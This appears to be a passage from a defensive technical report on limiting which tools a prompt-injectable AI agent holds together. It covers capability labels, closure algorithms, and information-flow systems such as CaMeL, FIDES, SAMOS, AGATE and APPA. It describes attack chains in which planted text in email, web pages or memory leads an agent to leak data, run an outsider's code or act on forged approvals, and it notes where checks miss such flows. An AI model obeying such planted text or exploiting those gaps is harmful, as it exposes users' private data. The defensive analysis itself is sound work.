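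Li, Tripunitara and Bizri also identify a problem with rules that apply only within a session. Suppose a system prevents anyone from using two conflicting roles at once. An employee can defeat the rule's purpose without breaking it by using the first role, ending the session, and finishing the task in the second role in a new session.

Taking a permission away may not prevent a forbidden combination either. In one of their examples, Bob places an order, loses permission to order goods, and then gains permission to authorise payments. He never has both permissions at once, but he can authorise payment for his own order. The office would make the same mistake if it let an agent read the payroll, withdrew `read_files` and then granted `send_email`, because the payroll would still be in the agent's context. A session's labels therefore have to include every tool the agent has used, unless it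 starts with a fresh context.

Separating agents provides less protection than separating people. Saltzer and Schroeder credited the computer scientist Roger Needham with observing that when a mechanism needs two keys, no single deception is enough to open it. An attacker has to deceive two employees separately, or the employees have to agree to cheat. But two agent sessions may run the same model and read the same files, so one planted instruction can compromise both. The human supervisor in the Rule of Two is closer to a second key than another agent session is.

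### Useful agents often need all three

The main objection to these rules is that they exclude the work people most want agents to do. Even answering a customer's question about an order requires U, P and S. Meta concedes that some popular uses will be hard to fit into its rule, such as background processes where human approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

Defenders of the rules can reply that even when a job needs all three capabilities, a single session may not. An agent might research a supplier on the web in one session and write an internal report from confidential files in another. Meta also allows some changes of capability within a session. An agent can begin with A and C while it browses the internet, then switch to internal systems, with no way back, after the developer disables its ability to communicate. Any text an attacker planted remains in the agent's context but can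 no longer cause a disclosure. The developer would also have to prevent the agent from changing important systems, because the planted text could still cause damage there.

How well splitting works depends on what passes between the sessions. If the first session can hand over only an order number, and ordinary software checks that the number is valid, a stranger has almost no way to get an instruction into the second session. A free-text summary of an email can include a planted instruction, as the morning session's notes did. Replying to the details of a customer's complaint usually requires such text, so splitting will not remove the conflict in that case.

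For those jobs, supervision is the only option left under the Rule of Two. If the office agent drafts 40 outside messages a day and the worker spends a minute checking each one, she loses 40 minutes a day. The check may also fail, as it did for most testers in Anthropic's permission study. Meta lists blind confirmation as one way a design that follows the rule can fail.

The objection is right about much customer correspondence, but it doesn't justify giving every session all eight tools. An agent that summarises internal documents doesn't need strangers' email, and one that researches public websites doesn't need customer records. The office can require approval only for sessions that need all three capabilities, so the worker sees fewer prompts.

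### Who assigns the labels

A tool's author knows its code best and could supply the labels, for example through MCP annotations. But the author may be dishonest or may not know how a customer will use the tool. Only the office knows local details, such as whether outsiders can upload files to its document store.

In *AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026), whoever deploys the agent writes a policy that sorts capabilities into groups and specifies which groups an agent may not hold together. Before the agent runs, a program reports where the policy would still let an agent have both access to sensitive data and an external channel. The program also lists legitimate workflows that the rules would block, but the policy's author has to describe those workflows in advance. In a banking policy, the program found a capability that no agent could obtain because of how the rules interacted.

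The program can find inconsistencies in a policy but can't check whether the policy's labels are true. Suresh and Gao acknowledge that the program "cannot compensate for an incorrectly trusted source".

In the office example, if the reviewers miss the S label on `fetch_page`, the trifecta rule accepts 28 toolsets that permit disclosure. If outsiders can upload documents but `read_files` has no U label, the rule accepts 24 such toolsets, including `read_files` with `send_email`.

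People are more likely to notice an unnecessary capability label than a missing one, because only the unnecessary label blocks work and draws complaints. When reviewers are unsure whether a tool has a capability, they should therefore add the label and remove it only after someone has shown that the tool lacks the capability. Adding labels too freely will block most of the agent's work, and employees may then press for exceptions or connect tools without asking.

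## Checking a whole toolset without listing every chain

The office agent has about 1.2 billion possible sequences of up to ten calls, but a program can check all of them for disclosure in at most 256 steps. The same method can determine whether any roads connect two towns. It marks every town directly reachable from the first, then every town reachable from those, and stops when it finds no new ones. It checks each road once, however many routes the roads allow.

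### Searching a graph of tools

To search a toolset this way, the program needs a graph with a point for each tool. An arrow runs from one tool to another if the first tool's result can supply the second tool's input, so a chain is a path along the arrows.

To check for disclosure, the program only needs to track the last tool on a path and whether the path has already supplied U and P. For eight tools, this gives 8 × 2 × 2 = 32 situations, each with at most eight possible next calls, so the check takes at most 256 steps. If a second path leads to the same situation, the program can skip it, because the agent's options from there are the same.

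For *n* tools, the search takes at most 4*n*² steps. That is at most 40,000 steps for 100 tools, compared with about 10²⁰ sequences of up to ten calls. This growth is polynomial, which computer scientists usually consider manageable. The search also covers chains of more than ten calls without extra steps.

Invariant Labs (2025) applied this idea to AI agents under the name toxic flow analysis. A toxic flow is a sequence of tool calls that would violate security, even though each tool may be harmless alone. Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes building the graph, then finding and scoring the toxic flows in it. Snyk, a security company, had bought Invariant Labs a month earlier.

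Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* gives the fullest account of the inputs. The analysis starts from the MCP servers, their tool lists, the agents' settings and the outside systems the tools reach. It then marks where outsiders can influence instructions, where data is sensitive and where a step crosses a trust boundary. It can also use records of what agents do in production.

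Each flow's score can reflect how sensitive the data is, how easily an attacker could exploit the flow, how much the agent can access and where the data would go. In the office, a flow that could send the payroll to any address should rank above one that could send a price list to a known supplier. The companies' descriptions give no formula for combining these factors, so a customer can't check why one flow ranks above another.

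In *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2026), the technology consultancy Thoughtworks called the method "a primary technique" for examining agents but rated it "Assess" rather than recommending it outright.

Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* lists two rules for combinations in the companies' scanner. One reports a possible data leak if an agent has an untrusted-content tool, a private-data tool and a public sink. The other reports possible destruction if an agent has an untrusted-content tool and a tool that can do irreversible damage, such as deleting a file or sending money.

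Neither rule covers running an outsider's code. The scanner would still flag `fetch_page`, `write_file` and `run_tests` together if it classified `write_file` as destructive because the tool can overwrite a file. Otherwise, the toolset would pass both rules.

The results also depend on how the scanner labels the tools. According to Snyk's *Agent Scan* documentation, the scanner starts the installed servers, retrieves their tool descriptions, and sends the tools' names and descriptions to Snyk for analysis. If the description of `fetch_page` mentions only downloading, the scanner could easily miss its S label. Starting a server runs its code, so Snyk advises users to scan untrusted servers in an isolated environment.

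### One context connects almost every tool

For a single agent, the graph usually adds little to the list of labels. The model can copy any earlier result into any later call, so the office agent's graph needs 64 arrows, one from every tool to each tool, including itself.

In such a graph, a path through U, P and S exists whenever the toolset has all three labels, so reviewers can check the labels instead of searching for a path. The scanner's data-leak rule also checks labels directly, and it allows one tool to fill several roles.

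A few tools accept no free text. `run_tests`, for example, might take no arguments. But it reads stored files, and `write_file` can put text from the context into those files, so the two tools are still connected.

Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* advises against relying on the model never to pass a stranger's text to a sensitive tool, an assumption reviewers could use to remove arrows. Its rule of thumb is that anything an agent can do for a user can also happen through a model's mistake or a prompt injection.

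A graph is more informative to reviewers when something outside the model keeps parts of a system separate. *AgentFlow* (2026), a method for analysing the source code of agent programs, checks for such separation. It reports a risk when text from a prompt can enter an agent's context, the program lets that agent call a sensitive tool, and the context can supply the tool's arguments. If a program has two agents and never passes text from one to the other, the graph has no path between them.

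### Closure: applying rules until nothing new follows

Drawing arrows between pairs of tools can also produce paths that don't work as attacks. *X-AgentRed* (2026), a system that searches for attacks on personal agents, draws an arrow whenever one tool's effect can satisfy a precondition of another. But a tool may have two preconditions that only two different tools can satisfy, so a path that includes just one of them may fail. A system that tries the attacks can discard such paths, but a reviewer who treats every path as dangerous will reject safe toolsets.

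Rules with several premises avoid this. The office needs three:

| Rule | Premises | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | U, P and S | Disclosure |
| 2 | U and W | A file whose contents an outsider chose |
| 3 | Such a file and X | An outsider's code runs |

A rule applies only when all its premises are present. A program starts with a toolset's labels and applies the rules until nothing new appears. The closure is the original labels plus everything the program derived from them. If it contains disclosure or code execution, the reviewers reject the toolset. They don't have to list {U, W, X} as a forbidden set, because the program derives that it is forbidden from rules 2 and 3.

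Spera, whose counterexample showed that two safe sets can form an unsafe one, gives a fast way to compute a closure:

1. For each rule, set a counter to its number of premises.
2. Put the toolset's labels in a queue.
3. Take the next item from the queue and subtract one from the counter of every rule that needs it.
4. When a counter reaches zero, add that rule's result to the queue, unless the program has found it already.
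5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the queue is empty.

For `fetch_page`, `write_file` and `run_tests`, the queue starts with U, S, W and X:

| Item taken | Rule 1 counter | Rule 2 counter | Rule 3 counter | Added to the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 2 | 2 | U, S, W, X |
| U | 2 | 1 | 2 | |
| S | 1 | 1 | 2 | |
| W | 1 | 0 | 2 | Outsider's file |
| X | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| Outsider's file | 1 | 0 | 0 | Code execution |
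| Code execution | 1 | 0 | 0 | |

The program rejects the toolset and can report that it did so because rule 2 applied, then rule 3. A reviewer can check those two steps by hand. Rule 1's counter stopped at one because only P is missing, so the reviewer also knows that adding any private-data tool would make disclosure possible.

The method's running time grows at most in proportion to *n* + *mk*, written O(*n* + *mk*), where *n* is the number of capabilities (including results such as disclosure), *m* is the number of rules, and *k* is the largest number of premises in a rule. This is because each capability enters the queue at most once and each rule's counter falls at most *k* times. The office has eight capabilities and three rules with at most three premises, so *n* + *mk* = 8 + 3 × 3 = 17. Collecting the labels adds a little work for each tool, so checking 100 tools is still fast.

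Computing the closure once covers chains of every length. If some chain leads to disclosure, each of its steps needs only conditions that were present at the start or came from earlier steps, so the program will derive those conditions in turn until it reaches disclosure. Conversely, if the program derives disclosure, the order in which it applied the rules gives a working chain, provided the rules are accurate and the model can pass any result to any tool.

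The program can't derive a result that depends on a missing rule or label. To cover the image route in the EchoLeak attack, for example, the reviewers would have to add an S for the chat window to the labels in the queue.

They can cover stored instructions in a similar way. Suppose they give `read_files` an extra label, R, for reading stored files, and add a rule that an outsider's file and R together produce U. The afternoon session starts with P, R and S, which are safe together. But if that session can read the company's documents after the morning session has written to them, they must also add an outsider's file to its queue. The new rule then produces U, and rule 1 produces disclosure.

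### The office agent's minimal unsafe sets

A minimal unsafe set permits a forbidden outcome but no longer does if the office removes any one of its tools. The eight tools have seven such sets:

| Minimal unsafe set | Outcome |
|---|---|
| `read_inbox`, `send_email` | Disclosure |
| `read_inbox`, `create_event` | Disclosure |
| `read_inbox`, `fetch_page` | Disclosure |
| `fetch_page`, `read_files` | Disclosure |
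| `fetch_page`, `query_customers` | Disclosure |
| `read_inbox`, `write_file`, `run_tests` | Code execution |
| `fetch_page`, `write_file`, `run_tests` | Code execution |

Each of the 168 unsafe toolsets contains at least one of these seven sets. Reviewers who checked all 28 pairs of tools would find the first five sets and miss the last two, so they would accept the same eight unsafe toolsets as the trifecta rule.

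A program can find one minimal unsafe set by starting with an unsafe toolset and trying to remove each tool in turn. If the remaining tools are still unsafe, it leaves the tool out. Otherwise it puts the tool back. Taking the office agent's tools in the order of the original table, it removes `read_inbox`, `read_files` and `query_customers`, because an outsider can still run code without them. It keeps `fetch_page`, removes `send_email` and `create_event`, and keeps `write_file` and `run_tests`. After eight closure runs, `fetch_page`, `write_file` and `run_tests` remain, which is the last set in the table.

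This gives reviewers a short explanation of what is wrong with a large toolset. It doesn't find every problem, and testing the tools in a different order may give a different set.

### Removing tools or dividing them

To make the agent safe by removing tools, the office has to remove at least one from each minimal unsafe set. The smallest choice is `read_inbox` and `fetch_page`, the two U tools. No single tool appears in all seven sets, and no other pair includes a tool from every set.

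The other options each remove four tools. The office can drop either the three outlets or the three private-data tools, plus either `write_file` or `run_tests`. No repair can keep both `read_inbox` and `send_email`, because they form an unsafe set by themselves.

The office can instead divide the tools between two agents so that neither agent has a complete unsafe set. One division is:

- `read_inbox`, `read_files`, `query_customers` and `write_file`, with the labels U, P and W
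- `fetch_page`, `send_email`, `create_event` and `run_tests`, with the labels U, S and X

The unsafe pairs determine most of the division. `read_inbox` can't share an agent with `fetch_page`, `send_email` or `create_event`, and `fetch_page` can't share one with `read_files` or `query_customers`. That leaves `write_file` and `run_tests`, which must go to different agents because each agent has a U tool. The only other valid division swaps these two.

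The two agents must not be able to pass anything to each other. If they shared the project folder, the first agent could save a stranger's code among the tests, and the second could run it. The first agent could also save customer records there. A test could then print those records into the second agent's context, and that agent could send them out with `send_email`. The office would need a way to enforce the separation while the agents run.

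### Do Spera's claims hold?

Two findings in Spera's paper support reviewing tools in combination. The closure method works as described, though Spera acknowledges that the logic behind it dates from the 1970s. Spera also shows that tool-by-tool review fails because some rules have more than one premise. If every rule had a single premise, anything two tools could achieve together would follow from one of them alone, so a reviewer could find it by checking each tool separately.

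Spera examined 900 records of agents or planned tasks from two public collections, ToolBench and TaskBench, to learn how common joint dependencies are. In 42.6% of the records (47.4% for ToolBench and 36.5% for TaskBench), at least one step needed several earlier capabilities together.

Most such dependencies are probably harmless, as when a travel agent compares packages after finding both flights and hotels. The 42.6% suggests that a model of agents needs rules with several premises, but it doesn't measure how many toolsets are dangerous.

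The measurement also needs independent confirmation. An automatic rule identified the dependencies in ToolBench. Two people labelled a 10% sample and agreed well (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement), but their agreement doesn't show how often the rule was right. Spera planned to repeat the study on two more collections, but the paper lists those results as pending. A follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), attributes the same 42.6% to sessions in a telecoms deployment with 12 capabilities, which doesn't match the first paper's account.

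Spera also compared programs that plan tool calls. In records with delays between steps, an ordinary workflow planner started a step before all its requirements were ready in 38.2% of the cases with joint dependencies, while a planner based on closure never did. Spera notes that the second result follows from how the planner works, so it confirms only that the code was correct. Spera discloses a provisional patent on the methods.

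Several of the paper's mathematical claims fail on small examples. A program can decide whether a set *B* is a minimal unsafe set in |*B*| + 1 closure runs, where |*B*| is the number of items in *B*, although the paper states that this problem is coNP-complete and therefore hard in general. The first run checks that *B* is unsafe, and each of the others checks that *B* becomes safe when one item is removed. The program doesn't need to test smaller subsets, because removing more items from a safe set can't make it unsafe.

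For `fetch_page`, `write_file` and `run_tests`, that makes four runs. The claim can be true only if P = NP, which would mean that thousands of problems have fast solutions that computer scientists believe don't exist. Spera's proof lists the same checks. Its argument for hardness starts from the problem of deciding whether a set touches every group in a list and would miss at least one group if any member were removed, but a program can solve that problem just as quickly. The follow-up repeats the claim. The correction helps reviewers because it means they can quickly verify any minimal unsafe set that somebody reports.

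The closure's growth as an agent gains capabilities is not submodular, although Spera states that it is. Submodularity would mean that a new capability never adds more to a set than to any of its subsets. If the only rule is that *a* and *b* together give *c*, then adding *b* to an empty set adds one capability, but adding *b* to a set that contains only *a* adds two, *b* and *c*.

The error matters because Spera uses submodularity to guarantee that a greedy method, which always picks the capability with the largest immediate gain, achieves at least 63% of the best possible result. Suppose *a* and *b* unlock 100 further capabilities together but none alone, while *c* and *d* each unlock one. With two choices, the greedy method picks *c* and *d* and ends up with 4 capabilities, while the best choice, *a* and *b*, gives 102. *Safety as Computation* (2026), which uses the same framework, repeats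 the claim.

The paper's "Safe Audit Surface" is also meant to show every capability an agent can safely gain, but it can miss some. Its proof assumes that the first safe addition is always the only missing premise of some rule. If an agent has only `read_files`, each of the office's three rules lacks two premises, so no capability fits that assumption, yet the office can safely add `send_email`. To find out whether a proposed tool is safe, a reviewer should add its labels and run the closure again.

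### Where the problem becomes hard

Checking a given toolset is easy, but finding the smallest set of tools to remove is hard. It is an example of the hitting-set problem, which asks for the fewest items that include at least one from every group in a list. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

The office avoids this difficulty because it has only five labels. A program can go through the 32 possible sets of labels, discard the seven unsafe ones, and count how many tools fit within each of the others. The set {P, S, W, X} keeps six tools, more than any other safe set, which confirms that removing the two U tools is the smallest repair. If some tools matter more than others, the program can add up their values instead of counting them. With 100 tools there would still be only 32 sets, but each new label doubles that number, and 30 labels would give more than a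 billion.

Listing every minimal unsafe set can take too long because there can be so many. Suppose an agent has 40 tools and 20 labels, each label belongs to two tools, and one harmful outcome needs all 20 labels. Choosing one tool for each label gives 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, minimal unsafe sets. Spera's follow-up is inconsistent about how quickly a program can produce such lists, describing the underlying problem as open in one place and crediting a 1995 paper with an efficient solution in another. Reviewers who only want to approve or reject a toolset don't need the list.

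Closure also assumes that a capability, once gained, remains available, which is a problem when actions can undo earlier results. The assumption holds for private data an agent has read, which stays in its context even after the tool is withdrawn, but not for the deleted patent application, where one call created a copy and later calls destroyed it.

Researchers in automated planning study actions that can make conditions true or false. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) showed that deciding whether some sequence of such actions reaches a goal is PSPACE-complete in general, which means it is at least as hard as NP-complete problems and probably harder. An earlier paper, *Complexity Results for Planning* (Bylander, 1991), found that this is true even if each action has only two preconditions and two effects. The problem is NP-complete if actions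 can only make conditions true, and as easy as closure if, in addition, no action requires a condition to be false.

Reviewers can still use closure as a fast, cautious estimate, though it produces more false alarms. For the patent application, they could treat "original deleted" and "archive deleted" as results that the deletion tool makes possible, and add a rule that the two together mean the document is lost. The program would then flag any agent that can delete both files. It would also flag an agent that always makes a new archive before deleting the original, because closure ignores order.

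The hardest case is a system in which programs can change who has which rights while it runs. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that whether a user could ever acquire a particular right to a particular object, such as a file, is undecidable in general. No program can answer that question correctly for every such system. The problem remains undecidable even if rights can never be removed, according to Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*. The number of users and files can still increase without limit, whereas a closure run works through a fixed list of capabilities and must eventually stop.

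Whether the general result applies to a system depends on the rules its designer chose for changing rights. A textbook chapter, *Foundational Results*, contrasts the result with a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder described in the same year. For that system, a program can answer the question in time proportional to the system's size.

The office agent's toolset is fixed during a session, so the problem doesn't arise. It could arise if the office added tools for creating accounts, changing who can open a folder or connecting new MCP servers. The simplest precaution is to leave those jobs to a person and recompute the closure after each change. The agent then couldn't set up a shared folder for a new supplier, so the worker would have to wait for an administrator.

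## Limiting combinations while the agent runs

Removing tools or dividing them between agents prevents the office agent from doing some of its intended work. The office can instead keep all eight tools in one session and have the software around the agent block a call when earlier calls have made it dangerous. Invariant Labs' rule for GitHub, which allows one repository per session, works this way. Information-flow control extends the idea to any data. It labels data by origin and secrecy, and blocks calls that would move the data somewhere not permitted for its labels.

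### Following one request

The capability labels U, P, S, W and X describe tools and stay the same throughout a session. Information-flow control labels the data instead. A data label usually records whether the data is trusted or an outsider may have written it, and who may read it.

Suppose the worker asks the agent to answer a customer's question about an order. The labels change as the agent works:

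| Step | Labels on the new data | Labels on the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The worker makes the request | Trusted; anyone may read it | Trusted; anyone |
| `read_inbox` returns the customer's email | Untrusted; worker and customer | Untrusted; worker and customer |
| `query_customers` returns the order | Trusted; all staff and the customer | Untrusted; worker and customer |

The context always takes the more restrictive value, so one untrusted item makes the whole context untrusted, and only people allowed to read every item may read it. Whatever the model writes next gets the same labels, because the software can't tell which parts of the context influenced the output.

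Before the agent calls `send_email`, a policy engine checks the labels against fixed rules. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe two basic ones:

- **Trust rule:** the agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted data has influenced the decision.
- **Reader rule:** the agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

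The reader rule allows the reply because the customer may read everything in the context, but the trust rule blocks it because the customer's email is untrusted. The office could therefore apply only the reader rule to email. If an attacker then planted instructions to send the order to a stranger, the engine would block the call. The agent might still follow other planted instructions, but it couldn't send the data to anyone not on the list of readers.

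The reader rule also prevents accidental leaks. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex's agent reads an email from Priya with quarterly sales figures and another from Marco, who isn't yet allowed to see the figures. Only Alex may read both emails, so the agent can't answer Marco without asking. For the same reason, the office agent couldn't answer one customer after reading another customer's email, even if the reply used nothing from that email.

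The check also has to cover the data that the call itself will read. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. If the engine checks only data already in the context, it will allow the call and detect the confidential data only after the email has been sent.

### Closing the outlets after reading mail

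The simplest version tracks only whether the agent has called `read_inbox` during the session. Once it has, the software blocks `send_email`, `create_event` and `fetch_page` until the session ends.

Of the office agent's 512 three-call sequences, 72 could disclose private data to an outsider. This rule blocks 60 of them. In the other 12, the agent calls `fetch_page` and reads documents or customer records, in either order, and then uses an outlet. The software can block those too by closing the outlets once the session has used both a U tool and a P tool.

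If the software also prevents `run_tests` from running files that the agent wrote after reading untrusted text, it blocks the two code-execution sequences. For this to work across sessions, the label has to stay with the stored file. The rules then interrupt 74 sequences and leave 438. Removing `read_inbox` and `fetch_page`, the smallest set of tools whose removal would fix the problem, would leave only 216.

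The advantage shrinks in longer sessions, because the outlets never reopen. The software would interrupt the roughly 82% of ten-call sequences that include an outlet call after both U and P. It would also block every reply to a customer's email, which is much of the agent's job.

### SAMOS: a gateway for MCP traffic

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, describes SAMOS, which applies a session-wide rule to MCP tools. The user's application connects to the MCP servers through a gateway, which checks every call.

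Each tool has two confidentiality labels, one for what it reads and one for where it writes. Each is either high or low. Optional labels describe what the tool needs, such as network access or certain files. The gateway also tracks a confidentiality level for the session.

Ntousakis applied SAMOS to the attack in which a public GitHub issue led an agent to publish private data. After the agent reads the public issues, the session's level is low. When the planted text leads the agent to request a file from a private repository, the gateway blocks the read. The user's request concerned only the public repository, so the agent can still carry it out.

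This case is the only evidence for SAMOS. The thesis includes no task-completion rates or tests against other attacks. The rule in this case could also block harmless work, because it stops the private read whether or not the agent would later have published anything. Under such a rule, the office agent couldn't read a public web page and then consult company documents for an internal report.

One label per tool is also too coarse for GitHub, where the same tool can read public and private files. Ntousakis suggests either having the tool report the confidentiality of each result or splitting it into two tools. Somebody still has to label every tool by hand, which Ntousakis considers the main limitation.

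### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the mail

Session-wide rules have to block the channels that can send data out because the model that chooses the tool calls has read untrusted text. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two models to keep that text away from the one choosing the calls. A privileged model receives the user's request and calls tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model can refer to the quarantined model's output by a name, such as "email summary 1", and pass it to a tool without reading it.

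This protects the choice of tools better than it protects their arguments. Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Text planted in the notes could make the quarantined model return an attacker's address, and the privileged model would send the document there.

CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, adds a way to track such values. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

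1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before it can see any untrusted data.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program and records which values came from which others.
3. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments against a policy.

In the example, the address came from the notes, so CaMeL treats it as untrusted. A policy could allow messages to known addresses and ask the user about any others.

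Planted text can change a value in the program, but it can't add a step that reads customer records. However, the model has to plan without knowing what the email contains. This works for a request to send a reminder to an address in the latest email. Planning is much harder for the office worker's request to "deal with this morning's messages", because each message may need different steps.

Researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the chat application Slack. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that it completed 67% of tasks and attribute many of the failures to the system treating all untrusted data as equally risky. The CaMeL paper claims strong guarantees against unintended actions and data theft but doesn't claim to have solved prompt injection. CaMeL also requires people to write and maintain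 its policies, and users may tire of approving exceptions.

Tallam and Miller, who work at a security company, also describe leaks through the program's behaviour. For example, if a program requests a web page once for every unpaid invoice, whoever runs the site can count the invoices even though no request contains private text. They also estimate that using two models to process ten emails could take more than ten seconds, which might be acceptable for overnight work but not for a live customer chat.

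### FIDES: hiding only what would close the outlets

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model plan one call at a time. When a tool returns data that would make the context's labels more restrictive, FIDES stores that data in a variable and shows the model the variable's name in its place, along with the rest of the result.

Suppose the worker asks the agent to check her latest emails and schedule a meeting if someone has requested one. FIDES stores the emails in variables and uses a quarantined model to check whether they contain a meeting request. The planning model receives only "yes" or "no", which makes it very hard for a stranger to plant an instruction. If the answer is "yes", the quarantined model extracts the details into another variable, which the planning model passes to `create_event`. The policy has to permit an action that depends on this one untrusted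 answer. It should also check the guest list, since the sender could have chosen the guests.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack tasks, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Without any rules, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the rules on, none succeeded against either. The benchmark's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers excluded these after inspecting them by hand.

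The rules cost a lot of usefulness. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking, with a simple average of the four environments:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary, with rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

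With GPT-4o, the rules caused a loss of 42 percentage points, and hiding data recovered about 8 of them. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's advantage over an ordinary agent with the same rules grew to 16 points. Costa and colleagues call the loss compared with unprotected systems "modest", but with GPT-4o it was 34 points. The researchers intended some of these failures. For example, many banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rules are meant to prevent. In other tasks, GPT-4o confused variable names or made unnecessary calls, so newer models may lose less.

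The security result also depended on unusually good labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could arrive in a trusted field. An office would have to decide which fields to trust without knowing where the next attack will appear. The researchers also left out the restriction to fixed answers such as "yes" and "no", because few of the benchmark's tasks needed it, so the results are little evidence of how well that restriction works.

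### AGATE: checking the authority as well as the data

Attackers can also plant false records of permission. In one test scenario, a user asks an agent to process two refunds if a standing authorisation exists, and to ask first if it doesn't. An attacker has changed the agent's memory file to include a false record that the user approved such refunds indefinitely.

In *AGATE*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a system that checks both who authorised an action and where its data came from. It accepts permissions the operator declared in advance and approvals the application recorded when a person granted them. Text in a file, an email or the agent's memory can't create an approval.

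By default, each approval covers one exact set of arguments, so a call with a different recipient needs a new approval. Each approval lasts 30 minutes and allows three uses. The operator can also limit the amount of each payment and the total, so an agent can't get around the per-payment limit by splitting a large refund into small ones.

AGATE can also defend against the user, which the other three systems don't attempt. The operator can decide that users' approvals don't count. That would help if employees shared an office agent with more access than they have themselves.

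AGATE checks where data came from by storing fingerprints of short pieces of text that the agent reads, then looking for matches in what the agent tries to send or write. This matching can miss transformed content. AGATE doesn't use a language model to make the decision, so it can't be made to follow instructions planted in the text.

The paper's 153 attack-chain records describe attacks that the researchers ran, including some with a single step and some that the model refused. Many of the runs took place without AGATE, so 153 is not the number of attacks it stopped. The paper gives no overall detection rate.

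A smaller test used 12 business scenarios on a platform where AGATE could block calls. The number of denials depended on what the operator had declared in advance:

| Tools declared in advance | Denials for missing authority | Denials because of the data or its path |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 | 5 | 23 |
| Only those each scenario needed | 5 | 16 |
| None | 11 | 8 |

These figures show that AGATE relies more on the data check when a declaration is broad. They don't measure how many attacks AGATE prevented, because one attack can cause several denials. On another platform, OpenCode, the connection the researchers tested could record suspicious calls but not block them.

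The data check also interferes with ordinary work. AGATE denied eight calls across 6 of 11 harmless file-processing tasks. The researchers attributed five denials to legitimate reuse of text, two to mistaken matches on file names, and one to a rule that worked as intended. A check that looks for copied text can easily mistake routine office work, such as copying a paragraph from one document into another, for a leak. The researchers did not measure how many tasks failed because of the denials.

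### Separate agents with narrow channels

Splitting the office's tools between two agents was safe only if the agents couldn't pass anything to each other. A narrow channel relaxes this condition by letting one agent send the other a few values in a fixed format.

APPA, the system by Kravchenko and colleagues, creates the second agent only when the first needs to read something untrusted. The second agent starts with a copy of the first agent's context and labels. It reads the text and returns only fields that the first agent specified beforehand, such as a yes-or-no answer, a number within set limits, or a choice from a list. APPA then discards the second agent's context. If the operator has decided to trust values in that format, the first agent's outlets stay open.

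In the office, the second agent could read a customer's email and return one of eight request types and a six-digit order number. That allows eight million messages, none of which is a written instruction. A stranger could still get the second agent to return another customer's order number. If the first agent then emailed the details of that order to the stranger, private data would leak through a valid field. Ordinary software should therefore check that the order belongs to the person who wrote the email.

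A free-text field would restore the original chain, because a summary of the email could carry a planted instruction to the first agent, which has access to private data and outlets. Labelling the summary as untrusted would prevent a leak, but only by closing the outlets again. FIDES keeps the outlets open by passing the summary in a variable that the planning model never reads. The agent can then send the worker a summary but can't base its next step on the summary's contents.

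A channel that reveals only a little information at a time can still leak secrets if someone uses it often enough. Twenty yes-or-no answers can identify any six-digit number, so an agent that answers questions about confidential files also needs a limit on how many questions it answers.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on 20 simulated corporate tasks. No attack succeeded in 600 runs, and the agents completed 88% to 90% of the tasks. Without enforcement, the agents completed 90% to 92.5%, but 30% to 39.5% of attacks succeeded. When the researchers removed the temporary agents, one model's completion rate fell from 88% to 56.5%, and still no attacks succeeded. On a second benchmark with APPA, the agents completed 64.2% to 76.7% of the tasks, and again no attacks succeeded.

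These results suggest that restricting an agent can reduce its usefulness much less than it did in the FIDES tests. But the same team designed the defence and the 20 corporate tasks, and wrote the policies to fit those tasks. Real office work is less predictable, and whoever writes a policy will not foresee every legitimate exception.

### What has reached products

Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, in May 2026, and its documentation describes the feature as experimental. By default, FIDES hides untrusted results from the main model and has a quarantined model process them.

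Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts GitHub issues. A planted instruction leads the agent to read a file of secrets, so its context is labeled private. When the agent then tries to post a public comment, the framework blocks the call. Developers can instead have the framework ask a person for approval. This brings back the problem of tired users approving everything, but the prompt shows which label triggered it.

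Microsoft and GitHub have also added experimental label checking to Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent. GitHub's MCP server can label its results, marking material from public repositories as public and untrusted. Copilot CLI checks these labels for some of the server's tools, but Microsoft acknowledges that it doesn't yet cover the rest or support other servers.

Microsoft has released an open-source gateway for other MCP servers. For each tool, someone has to describe the structure of its results, write a function that assigns labels, and write or choose a policy. This takes far longer than giving a tool a one-letter capability label, but the work still grows only with the number of tools.

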